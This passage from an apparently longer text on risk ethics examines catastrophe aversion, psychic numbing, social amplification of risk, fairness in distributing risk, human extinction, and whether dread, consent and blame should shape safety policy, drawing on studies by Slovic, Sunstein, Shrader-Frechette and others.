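People fear some disasters very little until they happen. The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and the first alone killed tens of millions of people. A low estimate of 20 million deaths for all three works out to an average of 200,000 a year over the century, although in most years nobody died in a pandemic. Scientists warned for decades that another would come, yet when COVID-19 spread in early 2020, hospitals in some of the world's richest countries ran short of masks and gowns. Millions of people died over the next two years.

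Three pandemics in a century means about a 3% chance in any year, or about one in nine over a four-year term of office. A politician who ignores the danger will usually get away with it, and stockpiling masks will usually seem to have been a waste of money. Many voters probably treated the risk as zero, as some people in McClelland's insurance study did. They had no recent disaster to picture, and no campaigner like Lois Gibbs was going door to door about it.

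The record of earlier pandemics, which anyone could have consulted in 2019, is better evidence of neglect than COVID-19 itself. A rare disaster can follow a sensible decision, just as a traveler can drive 300 miles out of fear and arrive safely. Stronger public fear in 2019 might have led governments to buy more masks, even if most of the people who felt it had no idea of the odds.

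## Is one disaster worse than the same number of separate deaths?

Mira feared Hazard B more than Hazard A because B would leave no country behind. People in the surveys behind Slovic's map also dreaded hazards that can kill many at once, but nobody asked them how many separate deaths they would accept to prevent one disaster. To test for catastrophe aversion, researchers have to offer people a choice between accidents of different sizes while keeping expected deaths about the same.

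### What people choose

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident on the London Underground are worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were. When they had to spend a safety budget on preventing either large accidents or small ones, 23% chose the large ones. The results suggested that people value safety on the Underground considerably more than safety on the roads, but this difference came entirely from concerns about control, voluntariness and responsibility, not from the possibility of a large accident.

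Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the small accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%. Rheinberger, in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (2010), gave lay people and hazard experts two tasks involving between 1 and 100 possible deaths. Neither group tried harder to avoid the larger accidents.

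Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, list 19 results from studies of this kind. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, a preference for a small chance of many deaths over a larger chance of a few. Three point to catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. Rheinberger and Treich warn that the choices were all hypothetical and that most involved fewer than 1,000 people, so the "catastrophes" may be on the scale of a bad train crash.

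Wording can also reverse people's answers. In a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Under one program, exactly 400 of them die. Under the other, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. Expected deaths are 400 either way, and 78% of people chose the gamble. But when Tversky and Kahneman described the same programs by how many people they would save, 72% chose the certain outcome. When Druckman later mentioned both the deaths and the survivors, 43% chose the certain outcome. These people don't seem to have had a settled view about whether a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths at once is worse than 400 certain deaths.

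One of the three results in favor of catastrophe aversion comes from a study of nuclear power by Itaoka and colleagues. But the participants focused on how many people an accident would kill and not on how likely it was, so they may have been neglecting probability, like Owen, instead of giving extra weight to large accidents, like Mira. Another comes from 22 senior French officials responsible for local safety. Their answers implied strong catastrophe aversion, but they may have been thinking of what a disaster would mean for someone in their position.

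People may prefer to prevent small accidents because they see them as someone's fault, not because they think deaths matter less when they happen together. Rheinberger's participants said afterwards that officials should be held responsible for repeated small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance. To someone who thinks this way, 25 accidents on the Underground that each kill one person show that the railway is badly run, whereas one accident that kills 25 may just be bad luck.

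Sharing a danger may also make it easier to bear. Friedl and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that might hit them alone than against one that would hit everyone in their group. In *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, Manghi and Di Cagno (2025) propose that people generally see a risk as less severe when more of the community shares it. To test this, they gave participants a 5% chance of losing their earnings from the experiment, either alone or with everyone else, and asked what they would pay to remove it. But this preference is about people's own losses, and someone who finds a shared risk easier to bear might still want a government to prevent disasters first.

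### Psychic numbing

Slovic has suggested that psychic numbing is another reason people don't give large accidents extra weight. He uses the term to mean that each additional death affects people less as the death toll rises. The first death in a news report can be upsetting, but few people feel any different when they hear that an earthquake killed 10,001 people instead of 10,000.

The idea resembles an older finding about the senses, known as Weber's law. A person notices the weight of an added coin when holding one coin but not when holding a suitcase. In 1997 Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues found that people judging life-saving programs similarly became largely insensitive to the number of lives saved as the number of people at risk grew. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that saving one more person can even seem less worthwhile, because knowing how many others will die reduces the satisfaction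 of helping.

The same person can experience both numbing and dread. A man may be terrified of a nuclear accident because he pictures a ruined city, yet feel no more afraid when he hears that it would kill 50,000 people instead of 5,000. He would rate nuclear power as both dreaded and catastrophic in a survey, but might still give the extra 45,000 deaths far too little weight when choosing between policies.

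Numbing also makes the choice studies a poor guide to what people value. Few people who feel little difference between 5,000 deaths and 50,000 would argue that the other 45,000 hardly matter. If numbing produced some of the thirteen results, those results reflect a limit on people's feelings that a government would have no reason to copy.

### Raising deaths to a power

Engineers and regulators had assumed the opposite, that the public minds large accidents more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones did more harm in total. Several analysts proposed a formula for this that treats an accident killing N people as equivalent to N^a separate deaths, where a is a number the analyst chooses. The expected harm from a hazard is then N^a multiplied by the probability of the accident.

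Suppose a dam has a 1-in-10,000 chance of bursting and killing 1,000 people. If a is 1, every death counts the same and the expected harm is 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1, the expected number of deaths. If a is 1.5, the accident counts as much as 1,000^1.5, or about 31,600, separate deaths, and the expected harm is about 3.2. An official who used 1.5 should be willing to spend about 32 times as much on the dam as one who used 1.

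If a is below 1, the formula represents catastrophe acceptance or numbing. Rheinberger estimated a at 0.84 from people's choices about road safety. The table also applies his estimate to the dam, but the road accidents in his study killed only a few people each, so applying it to 1,000 deaths extrapolates far beyond his data.

| | a = 0.84 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate deaths that one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as | 331 | 1,000 | 31,623 |
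| Expected cost at a 1-in-10,000 chance | 0.033 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Weight of the thousandth death (a single death = 1) | 0.28 | 1 | 47 |

Some European regulators use a similar rule, drawn as a line on a graph of how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. The line separates tolerable risks from intolerable ones. If its steepness is 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and if it is 2, a hundred times rarer. Rheinberger notes that many agencies justify giving large accidents extra weight by appealing to society's aversion to them, but that there was no evidence that lay people wanted this extra weight.

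### Accidents as signals

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rejected all such formulas, whatever the value of a. They argued that the harm an accident does to society depends less on the number of deaths than on what it signals about future danger.

Changing a would not help, because one raised to any power is still one, so the formula treats all accidents that kill one person as equally serious. But people learn far more about future danger from a meltdown that kills one person than from a fatal skid on ice. The formula works even less well for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to Kasperson and colleagues, the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, so N and N^a are both zero. Yet few accidents in American history had cost society so much. It devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and to less use of reactors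 around the world.

Someone who cares only about expected deaths can still reasonably react strongly to a small accident if it signals a larger risk. Suppose a country has 100 reactors, and engineers think each has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 a year. A small accident then kills one worker and reveals a fault in the design, and the engineers raise their estimate to 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths are now 100 a year, 90 more than before, and will stay that high until someone fixes the fault. People can therefore be much more upset by this accident than by a fatal car crash without being catastrophe averse.

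People can also misread a signal. If the worker died because he fell off a ladder, the accident provides almost no evidence about the reactor, but the word "reactor" in the headline may frighten people anyway. They would be making the same mistake as Ruth, and investigators could correct it by explaining how he died. An official who uses the N^a formula treats the extra concern as a fixed preference about numbers, and so has no reason to find out what people think the accident has shown.

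### How reactions spread

Signals reach most people through others. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson and colleagues set out a framework for tracing this, comparing society to a stereo receiver that can make a signal louder or softer. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends act as "stations" that receive information about a danger, select parts of it, interpret them and pass them on.

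Amplification happens in two stages. First, information spreads, and it has more effect if there is a lot of it, if experts disagree in public, if the reports are dramatic, or if they use words that call up strong images, such as "dump" for a waste site. People then decide what the information means and what to do about it. Their values, their social groups and the signal they see in the event all affect these decisions. A place may also become stigmatized, so that people avoid it long after they have forgotten the details.

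The reactions also have effects, which can spread far beyond the people the accident harmed. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers were pleased until worldwide sales of the cheese, including their own, fell by more than 25%. In another case, someone killed seven people by putting cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. Slovic and Weber (2002), in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events*, report that more than 125,000 articles followed in print alone, and that the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, lost more than $1 billion.

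Amplification can even increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues say shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of operation.

The framework also covers dangers that attract too little attention, such as radon in homes. Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascades explain this neglect less easily. The public can fear one danger too much and another too little, perhaps partly because the first draws attention away from the second. In 1984, when the public was very anxious about chemicals in food and water, the Environmental Protection Agency examined the pesticide ethylene dibromide. It concentrated on food and water, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also exposing people to the chemical. News reports therefore warned of tainted food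 and water but not of the air.

Kasperson and colleagues admit that they offer a framework and not yet a theory. The framework can describe almost any reaction afterwards, because it can call a risk amplified if the event caused alarm and attenuated if it didn't, but a theory would have to predict which would happen. Kasperson and colleagues also claim that amplification can correct technical assessments, because these leave out costs like the fall in cheese sales. Those costs are real, and someone planning a response to a poisoning should expect them. But they depend on how people react, so they don't show that the danger was greater than the experts said. They also don't support a high value of *a*, because seven deaths from poisoned Tylenol cost far more than many larger accidents.

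### Keeney's conflict

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that avoiding disasters conflicts with sharing risks fairly, even if expected deaths stay the same.

In the simplest case, two people face independent risks of death that add up to a fixed total, s. If one person's risk is s/2 + d and the other's is s/2 − d, the chance that both die is the product of the two, s²/4 − d². This is largest when d is zero, so the chance of losing both people is greatest when their risks are equal.

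| | Risks of 0.2 and 0 | Risks of 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 80% | 81% |
| One person dies | 20% | 18% |
| Both die | 0% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Most people would think it fairer to give each of two people a 0.1 risk of death than to give one of them a risk of 0.2. But a catastrophe-averse official should prefer the unequal risks, because they cannot kill both people. Under the formula, the expected cost is 0.2 for the unequal risks and 0.18 + 0.01 × 2^a for the equal risks, so the equal risks cost less only if a is below 1. Keeney proved more generally that any measure based on the number of deaths that favors equal risks must also favor gambling with lives.

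Fair-minded people may accept the extra 1% chance of losing both people in order to treat them equally, not because they like disasters. A formula that contains only the total number of deaths cannot represent that reason, because it leaves out who was at risk.

In an experiment by Keller and Sarin, a hundred islanders face a deadly disease and medicine is scarce. A health officer can either give everyone the same low dose, leaving each with a 10% chance of dying, or give all the medicine to the 50 who live in the north. The northerners would then have a 5% chance of dying and the southerners 15%. Expected deaths are 10 in both cases. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, and Rheinberger and Treich count this among the results that show catastrophe acceptance. But the standard deviation of the death toll is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, so equal doses are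 barely more catastrophic. When the researchers asked which option was fairer, the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that people care about fairness, but it provides very little evidence about how they judge disasters.

Another test produced contradictory results. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), asked whether it is better to lose one unidentified person out of 100 for certain, or to expose each of the 100 to an independent one-in-100 risk of death. Under the second option, there is about a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more do. Of 118 people, 100 preferred the certain loss, the catastrophe-averse choice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

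Keeney's result also depends on the risks being independent. Suppose two workers toss a coin to decide which of them does a job that carries a 0.2 chance of death. Each has the same 0.1 chance of dying, but they can't both die because only one will do the job. Where people can take turns or draw lots, a government may be able to have both fairness and safety from disaster. The conflict between the two is also tiny when risks are small. If two people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk, the chance that both die is one in a trillion. Hazard A and Hazard B gave everyone the same individual risk, so Mira can prefer A without being unfair to anyone.

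Fairness can also mean equal outcomes instead of equal chances, a distinction Keeney and Winkler (1985) draw in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*. The coin toss gives the workers equal chances, but afterwards one may be dead and the other alive. Their outcomes are guaranteed to be equal only if they live or die together. By that standard, Hazard B would be better than Hazard A because it leaves either everyone alive or everyone dead, but hardly anyone would call that a good reason to prefer it.

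### What a disaster destroys besides lives

A shared fate can be better for some groups, though. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which has a fatal defect. Nobody knows which. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying, whichever planes they choose. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that they all survive and a one-in-four chance that they all die, leaving none of them to grieve. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together.

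The president and vice president of the United States, by contrast, do not travel together, because losing both would leave the government without its top two leaders. The two cases differ because of how the deaths would affect everyone else, not because of how many people are on the plane. Grief is a reason for deaths to happen together, but a government that needs someone to take over has reason to keep its leaders apart.

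A community may also depend on having enough survivors. If a plane crash kills 300 people from 50 cities, each city carries on, but if 300 people die in one village, the school and the clinic may close and the survivors may have to move away. This is a good reason to consider the second disaster worse, but N^a would give both the same weight because the number of deaths is the same. A smooth curve also cannot show the sudden increase in harm that may occur when a village loses its last doctor or a country loses its government.

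Some of these losses are further deaths. If a flood kills a town's doctors and their patients die the next winter for lack of care, an analyst should add the patients to the expected deaths from floods. Also giving the doctors' deaths extra weight would count the same harm twice. But a count of deaths doesn't include the loss of a language, or of a way of life that people valued. Anyone who thinks such a loss matters should weigh it separately and say how much weight they give it.

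Irreversibility is harder to use as an argument, because every death is irreversible. For the argument to work, the word has to mean that a society loses the chance to recover or to do better next time. When accidents kill a few people at a time, regulators can act on the early deaths. They can ban a faulty heater after the tenth death, for example, and save the people it would have killed later. After a single disaster, there may be nothing left to correct. This is partly a difference in expected deaths, since an analyst who allows for the ban will expect fewer deaths from the heater. But if a disaster destroys the institutions that could learn from it, all later generations may be worse off, and that loss is in addition to the deaths.

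One reply to all these arguments is that each death matters equally to the person who dies. A woman who drowns when a dam bursts loses as much as a woman who drowns alone in a lake, however many others die in the flood. If a is 1.5, the thousandth death in the flood counts 47 times as much as the death in the lake, which would be hard to explain to the second woman's family. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought decision makers have a moral duty to save as many lives as they can, which means setting a at 1.

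Slovic and Weber point out that counting all deaths equally is a value judgment too. Someone might give more weight to the deaths of children, or of people who had no choice about the risk. The reply is still a strong objection to giving a death more weight merely because others happened at the same time, but it is much weaker against Mira's view, since she weighs every death the same and then adds the loss of the country.

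### Human extinction

Mira's argument is strongest if a disaster kills everyone. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would prevent all the generations that might have followed.

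Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested a version of this question in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with more than 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most agreed that humanity should try to prevent extinction, but only about a quarter judged it uniquely bad, in the sense that going from 80% to 100% is a greater loss than going from zero to 80%. Someone who counted only deaths would agree with the majority, since going from zero to 80% kills four times as many people as going from 80% to 100%.

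More people agreed with Parfit when the question drew their attention away from the dying. Nearly half agreed when the question was about zebras, or when humanity ended because people could no longer have children. Agreement also rose when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a large majority judged extinction uniquely bad if it meant losing an extremely good future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and overlook what would come later.

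The same oversight can affect professional estimates. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner tried to put a price on preventing human extinction in 2100. He multiplied 12 billion people by $28 million each to get $336 quadrillion. Rheinberger and Treich say he chose such a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, when the Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million. His total includes only the people alive in 2100, and someone who shares Parfit's view would say he should have added the lives that would never begin instead of raising the value of each life.

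It is unclear which of the participants' answers a government should take as their considered view. A reminder about the future might have helped them notice something they already cared about, or it might have suggested what the researchers wanted to hear. Telling participants that the future would be extremely good also changed the facts of the case, so those who then changed their answers were not necessarily correcting a mistake.

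The reply that each death matters equally to the person who dies does not settle the question either, because extinction would also keep future people from being born, and someone who is never born does not die. Some philosophers conclude that the absence of these people harms nobody and that extinction is bad mainly because of the deaths. Others think a world in which these people live good lives would be better, even if nobody would miss it. Mira can accept that all deaths count equally and still fear extinction far more than any other disaster, but she has to take a side in this disagreement.

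## Do dread, involuntariness and unfamiliarity matter morally?

Mira thinks a disaster can destroy something that a count of deaths leaves out. Defenders of rival rationality believe much the same about risks that kill one person at a time. They think it matters whether the victim agreed to the risk, who profited from it and how much she suffered before she died. If they are right, an expert can't prove that people are mistaken about a hazard just by pointing out that it causes few deaths.

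### The case for rival rationality

Slovic ended *Perception of risk* by arguing that there is wisdom as well as error in public attitudes. If experts and the public mean different things by "risk", choosing between the meanings is an ethical question, and engineers' training gives them no special authority to answer it. Even an agency of honest, competent engineers might then allow more risk than the public wants.

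In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1991) attacked what she called the probabilistic strategy, the belief that rational and informed people want to avoid a risk in proportion to the chance that it will kill someone. Chauncey Starr and Christopher Whipple had argued, citing research by Harry Otway, that most of the disagreement over nuclear power came from different beliefs about the chance of an accident. But Shrader-Frechette points out that Otway found no significant difference between supporters and opponents on any item about risk, and that the three significant differences were all about benefits. Supporters strongly believed that nuclear power provided economical energy, a higher quality of life and an essential good for society, while opponents were unsure or mildly disagreed.

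Otway's results count against Starr and Whipple, but they are weaker evidence of a clash of values, because whether nuclear power is economical is largely a question of fact and one side may have been wrong about it.

Values clashed more clearly between two groups of experts who studied nuclear power. According to Shrader-Frechette, a Ford Foundation group and the Union of Concerned Scientists agreed on how likely accidents were and how much harm they would do. The Ford group looked for the option with the best expected result and recommended nuclear power. The Union used maximin, which avoids the worst possible outcome, and recommended against it. Because the two groups differed over which rule to use, more data about reactors would not have settled their disagreement.

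Shrader-Frechette also imagines an invitation to play Russian roulette with a one-in-17,000 chance of firing a bullet, which matches a well-known estimate of a reactor's yearly chance of a core melt. She thinks a person could reasonably refuse and even call the odds irrelevant. Refusing is reasonable because the game offers nothing in return for the risk, but the odds are still relevant. Someone forced to play would surely pay more to escape a one-in-six chance of death than a one-in-17,000 chance. Anyone who wouldn't would be neglecting probability, as Owen does.

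### Sunstein's reply

In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of a collection of Slovic's papers, Sunstein argued that some of Slovic's own findings undermine rival rationality. Slovic had compared how toxicologists and ordinary people responded to statements such as "there is no safe level of exposure to a cancer-causing agent" and "if you are exposed to a carcinogen, then you are likely to get cancer". These are claims about biology. Someone who wrongly believes the second will fear a trace of a carcinogen in her water far too much, and she can't defend that fear by saying she has different values from the toxicologists.

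Sunstein also describes a comparison of public and expert concerns the EPA made in the late 1980s. The public's five greatest health concerns included radioactive waste, radiation from nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, but the agency's experts thought none of these deserved a high level of concern. The experts were much more worried about radon and other indoor air pollution, which the public ranked lowest.

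These rankings fit both sides of the argument. A homeowner who cares about consent and control has a reason to rank radon below nuclear waste, because nobody imposes it on her and she can test for it and ventilate her basement. But she may also rank it lower because she doesn't know that radon causes lung cancer.

Some populists deny that the public is ignorant. At a 1994 Senate hearing, Senator Joseph Biden claimed that Americans were sure coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactions did, but feared reactors more anyway. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" for political scientists to assume that people would change their cultural values if they knew the data. If Biden was right about what people knew, they weren't making Ruth's mistake about the death toll. But their fear may still not be a considered value, since people who neglect probability can also know the facts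 and stay afraid.

Sunstein (1997), in *Bad Deaths*, reported that people will pay extra to avoid deaths that they especially dread, can't control, don't choose to risk, or consider unfairly distributed. He thought some of these judgments came from confusion and selective attention, but he argued that governments should give special attention to deaths that place heavy burdens on other people, follow unusual pain and suffering, or involve an unfair distribution of risk. A regulator who accepts this has to examine each of these features separately.

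### Involuntariness and consent

A doctor may not expose a patient to a risky experiment without consent, even if the doctor understands the odds much better. Shrader-Frechette applies the same principle to dangerous facilities, arguing that imposing a hazard on people is justified only if they understand it, freely agree to it, and are compensated. This explains how someone can reasonably object to a very small risk. If a factory owner exposes villagers to a one-in-a-million chance of death for his own profit without asking them, they have a complaint about how he treated them, however few are likely to die.

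Sunstein replies that people face few causes of death wholly involuntarily, and that what matters is how much they would have to give up to avoid them. A woman who breathes smog could move to the country, but she might have to leave her job and see less of her friends. A skier worried about avalanches can stay in the hotel. People would call the first risk involuntary and the second voluntary, although both women have a choice and the main difference is how much they would have to give up to avoid the danger. On this view the government should concentrate on risks that are hard for individuals to avoid but cheap for it to reduce, and it doesn't need to decide which are truly involuntary.

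How hard a risk is to avoid explains much of what people mean by "involuntary", but not all of it. Suppose two men work with the same poisonous fumes, and neither could easily find another job. One employer explains the danger and pays extra for it, while the other hides it. Leaving would be equally hard for both men, but only the second employer has deceived anyone. A worker can also know all the facts and accept a dangerous job because his family would otherwise go hungry. His agreement does little to justify the risk if his employer could cheaply remove the danger.

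It is much less clear that a death from an involuntary risk is worse than one from a voluntary risk. Suppose a helicopter can rescue either two skiers or one villager from an avalanche. Few people would want the crew to save the villager instead of the skiers on the grounds that he hadn't chosen to be in danger. A government may still have good reason to do less for skiers, because they can protect themselves and might resent a ban on skiing. In that case, involuntariness affects who should prevent a death and who owes the victims something, but it doesn't make the death itself worse.

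Consent is also hard to get when a risk affects many people. Every driver endangers pedestrians but could not ask all of them for permission. Shrader-Frechette proposes that communities negotiate a package of compensation and safety measures. She reports that the local balance of costs and benefits from a proposed nuclear waste store in Tennessee changed from negative to positive after a citizens' task force became involved. But the state government opposed the store, and Congress cancelled the plan in 1987. A town may consent to a risk that the rest of the state rejects, and a poor town may accept money for a risk that a rich town would refuse at any price.

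### Control and blame

A train passenger can't see the signals or apply the brakes. Car drivers can reduce their chance of dying by driving carefully, although many overrate their skill. A good estimate of the risk already includes the effect of careful driving, so a regulator who also gave uncontrollable risks extra weight for this reason would count that effect twice.

But lack of control also means that someone else has power over the passenger's life, and it matters whether she can hold that person to account. Holding someone to account is harder when the harm takes a long time to appear. An official who approves a chemical that causes cancer thirty years later may be dead or retired before anyone finds out. Voters can't remove him, and his successors learn about the mistake too late to protect the people he exposed.

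Shrader-Frechette thinks nuclear power lacked accountability. She criticizes the Price-Anderson Act, an American law that limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. She puts the limit at $640 million, although Congress had raised it to about $7 billion in 1988. By her figures, property damage alone could reach $17 billion. She argues that if serious accidents really are very unlikely, the industry would risk little by accepting full liability.

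A rough calculation supports her. If a core melts once in 17,000 reactor-years and each meltdown does $17 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 million per reactor per year, which a power company could probably afford. The public may reasonably wonder why an industry that trusts its own estimates needs a limit on its liability. However, an insurer that trusted the estimates might still refuse full cover, because a single $17 billion claim could bankrupt it. The limit is therefore only weak evidence that the industry privately thinks accidents are likely, but people who would bear the uninsured losses still have a legitimate complaint.

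In 2006 the British philosopher Jonathan Wolff argued that standard methods of assessing risk pay too little attention to what causes a hazard. He had studied British railway safety, where fatal crashes had led to demands that the railways spend far more to prevent a death than road authorities do. A cracked rail can kill passengers whether frost cracked it or a company left it cracked to save money, but someone is to blame only in the second case. The American philosopher Mark Sagoff observed that people mourn the victims of a natural flood, but when a dam breaks they also deeply resent the deaths.

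Blame is a good reason to investigate a crash, punish negligent managers and compensate the families, but it doesn't follow that governments should spend more to prevent a railway death than a road death. If the same money would prevent more deaths on the roads, spending it on railways means that more people die so that others can avoid a more blameworthy kind of accident. Blame also can't fully explain the public's demands. Drunk drivers are plainly to blame for the people they kill, but these deaths rarely lead to a public inquiry. Someone who cared about blame would want to do as much about drunk driving as about negligent railway companies.

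### Who bears the risk and who gains

Shrader-Frechette imagines a society of 1,000 people in which 100 workers do all the dangerous work. On a welfare scale from 1 to 100, each worker has 1 and everyone else has 90. In a second society, people take turns doing the work, and everyone has 35. The first society has the higher average welfare, at 81.1, but many people would prefer the second because it doesn't sacrifice the workers for the comfort of the rest.

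Compensating the workers, like taking turns, could make the first society fairer. Suppose each of the 900 gives up 10 units of welfare for this, and half of the total is wasted. Each worker would then have 46 units and everyone else 80, so everyone would be better off than in the second society. So unfairness is a reason to share burdens and benefits differently, which may not require reducing the total risk.

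But compensation doesn't always work. Nobody can compensate a person who has died, and future generations can't agree to a risk or bargain over payment. Shrader-Frechette thinks a society may have to give up the benefits of a risk that it can avoid but can't compensate people for. Sunstein also counts unfair distribution among the features that deserve special attention. Both sides therefore accept that fairness matters, though they may disagree about how many extra deaths a government should accept for its sake.

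People who appeal to fairness don't always act on it. In a poll that Shrader-Frechette cites, only 10 to 12% of Americans would choose to live within a mile of a nuclear power plant or a hazardous waste facility. A man who fights a waste site near his home because it would be unfair should also object if the company moves it to a poorer town with less political influence. If he loses interest as soon as it moves, he was probably protecting himself. His motive may be understandable, but it gives the government no reason to put the site in the other town.

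### Dread and suffering

Most people would rather die suddenly than after a year of severe pain. If two deaths would shorten someone's life by the same number of years, the painful one is worse for her, and a government has a reason to prevent it first. But people may also dread a death because they can picture it easily or have recently seen it in a film, and neither makes the death worse for the person who dies.

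The arsenic experiment at Harvard shows how to tell the difference. Its vivid description of cancer may have taught the students that the disease was worse than they had thought. If so, the amounts they would pay to eliminate the smaller and larger risks should have risen by about the same proportion. Instead, the description raised the mean payment about 3.6-fold for the one-in-a-million risk and by only 4% for the risk ten times larger. Even allowing for the small groups, concern about suffering can't easily explain this pattern.

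### Will people trade lives to avoid a bad death?

Economists study people's priorities by comparing what they would pay to prevent deaths from dreaded causes and from ordinary ones. If each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

People may place a higher value on preventing one kind of death for reasons unrelated to dread. A woman who drives every day and never takes the train might pay more for safer roads than for safer railways, even if she thinks a train crash would be a worse way to die. In *Dread risks*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006) therefore set out to estimate how dread and a person's own chance of dying from a given cause each affect the value of a statistical life. They found Sunstein's argument for a "bad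 death" premium convincing in certain circumstances.

*Valuation of health and safety benefits* describes three studies on dread for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace safety. The first, by researchers in Newcastle, concentrated on causes that usually kill people instantly or almost instantly, such as road and rail accidents. Because these deaths rarely involve long suffering, a premium for preventing them would need a different justification from a premium for preventing cancer deaths, perhaps one based on blame or lack of control.

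By 2001 the regulator had decided to value preventing a cancer death at twice the figure for a road death. In 2014 W. Kip Viscusi, Joel Huber and Jason Bell estimated a much smaller premium from a large American survey. Respondents' answers implied a value about 21% higher than the typical figure for sudden deaths, even though the cancer would appear only after ten years.

The size of the premium can change which deaths a government should prevent. Suppose it can spend $40 million to prevent either 10 road deaths or 7 cancer deaths. With a premium of 21%, the 7 cancer deaths count as about 8.5 road deaths, so the government should spend the money on the roads. If a cancer death counts double, the 7 count as 14, and the government should prevent the cancer deaths even though three more people would die. The case for spending on the roads is stronger if the people who would die there are young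 and those who would get cancer are old, because preventing each road death would then save more years of life.

These studies mostly asked people what they would pay to protect themselves. Someone who would pay twice as much to avoid cancer might still refuse to let three more strangers die for the same reason. Researchers have to ask people about that trade directly to learn whether they would accept it.

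The premiums are also far too small to explain some policies. Shrader-Frechette reports that before 1982, American safety rules implied spending $30,000 to save a car passenger and $5 million, about 167 times as much, to save a steelworker. Even if a steelworker's death were twice as bad because he suffered more or had less choice about the risk, most of the difference would remain unexplained.

### Unfamiliarity and weak evidence

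A hazard can be unfamiliar because it is new or because scientists know little about it. Methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, was already widely used when the EPA listed it as a probable human carcinogen in 1987. It caused cancer in mice but not in rats or hamsters, and two studies of exposed workers had found no significant increase in cancer deaths. According to Shrader-Frechette, industry scientists estimated the yearly chance of death from lifetime exposure at about 1 in 27 million, while other scientists estimated it at about 1 in 244,000. The estimates differ about 110-fold because the two groups used different models to predict human risk from animal data.

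When evidence is this poor, governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same products. Estimates of how much the sweetener saccharin would increase bladder cancer differed by a factor of about ten million. The United States allowed saccharin and banned cyclamates, another kind of sweetener, while Canada did the reverse. A shopper could distrust both without rejecting science, because the evidence was still unclear.

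Very small probability estimates deserve particular suspicion because they may leave out more likely ways for things to go wrong. Shrader-Frechette compares them to the odds of a royal flush, the best hand in poker. A fair five-card deal produces one about once in 650,000 hands. But if there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the dealer is cheating to produce one, most of the true chance comes from cheating. Similarly, an engineer may correctly calculate that a valve and its backup will almost never fail together by accident, but overlook the chance that someone will sabotage both.

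Waiting to learn more can save lives, even when a new product is probably safer than an old one. The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser imagined a choice between two pesticides. The first causes about 10 cancers a year. The second has a 5% chance of causing 100 a year and a 95% chance of causing none, an average of 5. They thought any rational person would rather face the second. If nobody can learn more about the second pesticide, choosing it does minimize expected deaths.

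But suppose the second pesticide is new and a one-year study would reveal whether it causes cancer. Keeping the old pesticide during the study adds 5 expected cancers. Afterwards, the government can choose the new one if it is harmless and the old one if it isn't, which reduces the expected number of cancers to 5% of 10, or 0.5 a year. That is 4.5 fewer a year than if it had permanently adopted the new pesticide without a study, so during the second year after the study, the total prevented exceeds the 5 added by waiting.

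The case for waiting is weaker if the government can learn just as quickly by using the new pesticide and withdrawing it at the first sign of harm. This rarely works for cancer, which may appear decades after exposure. Caution about something new therefore makes most sense when a study could give an answer fairly soon and the harm would be delayed or hard to reverse.

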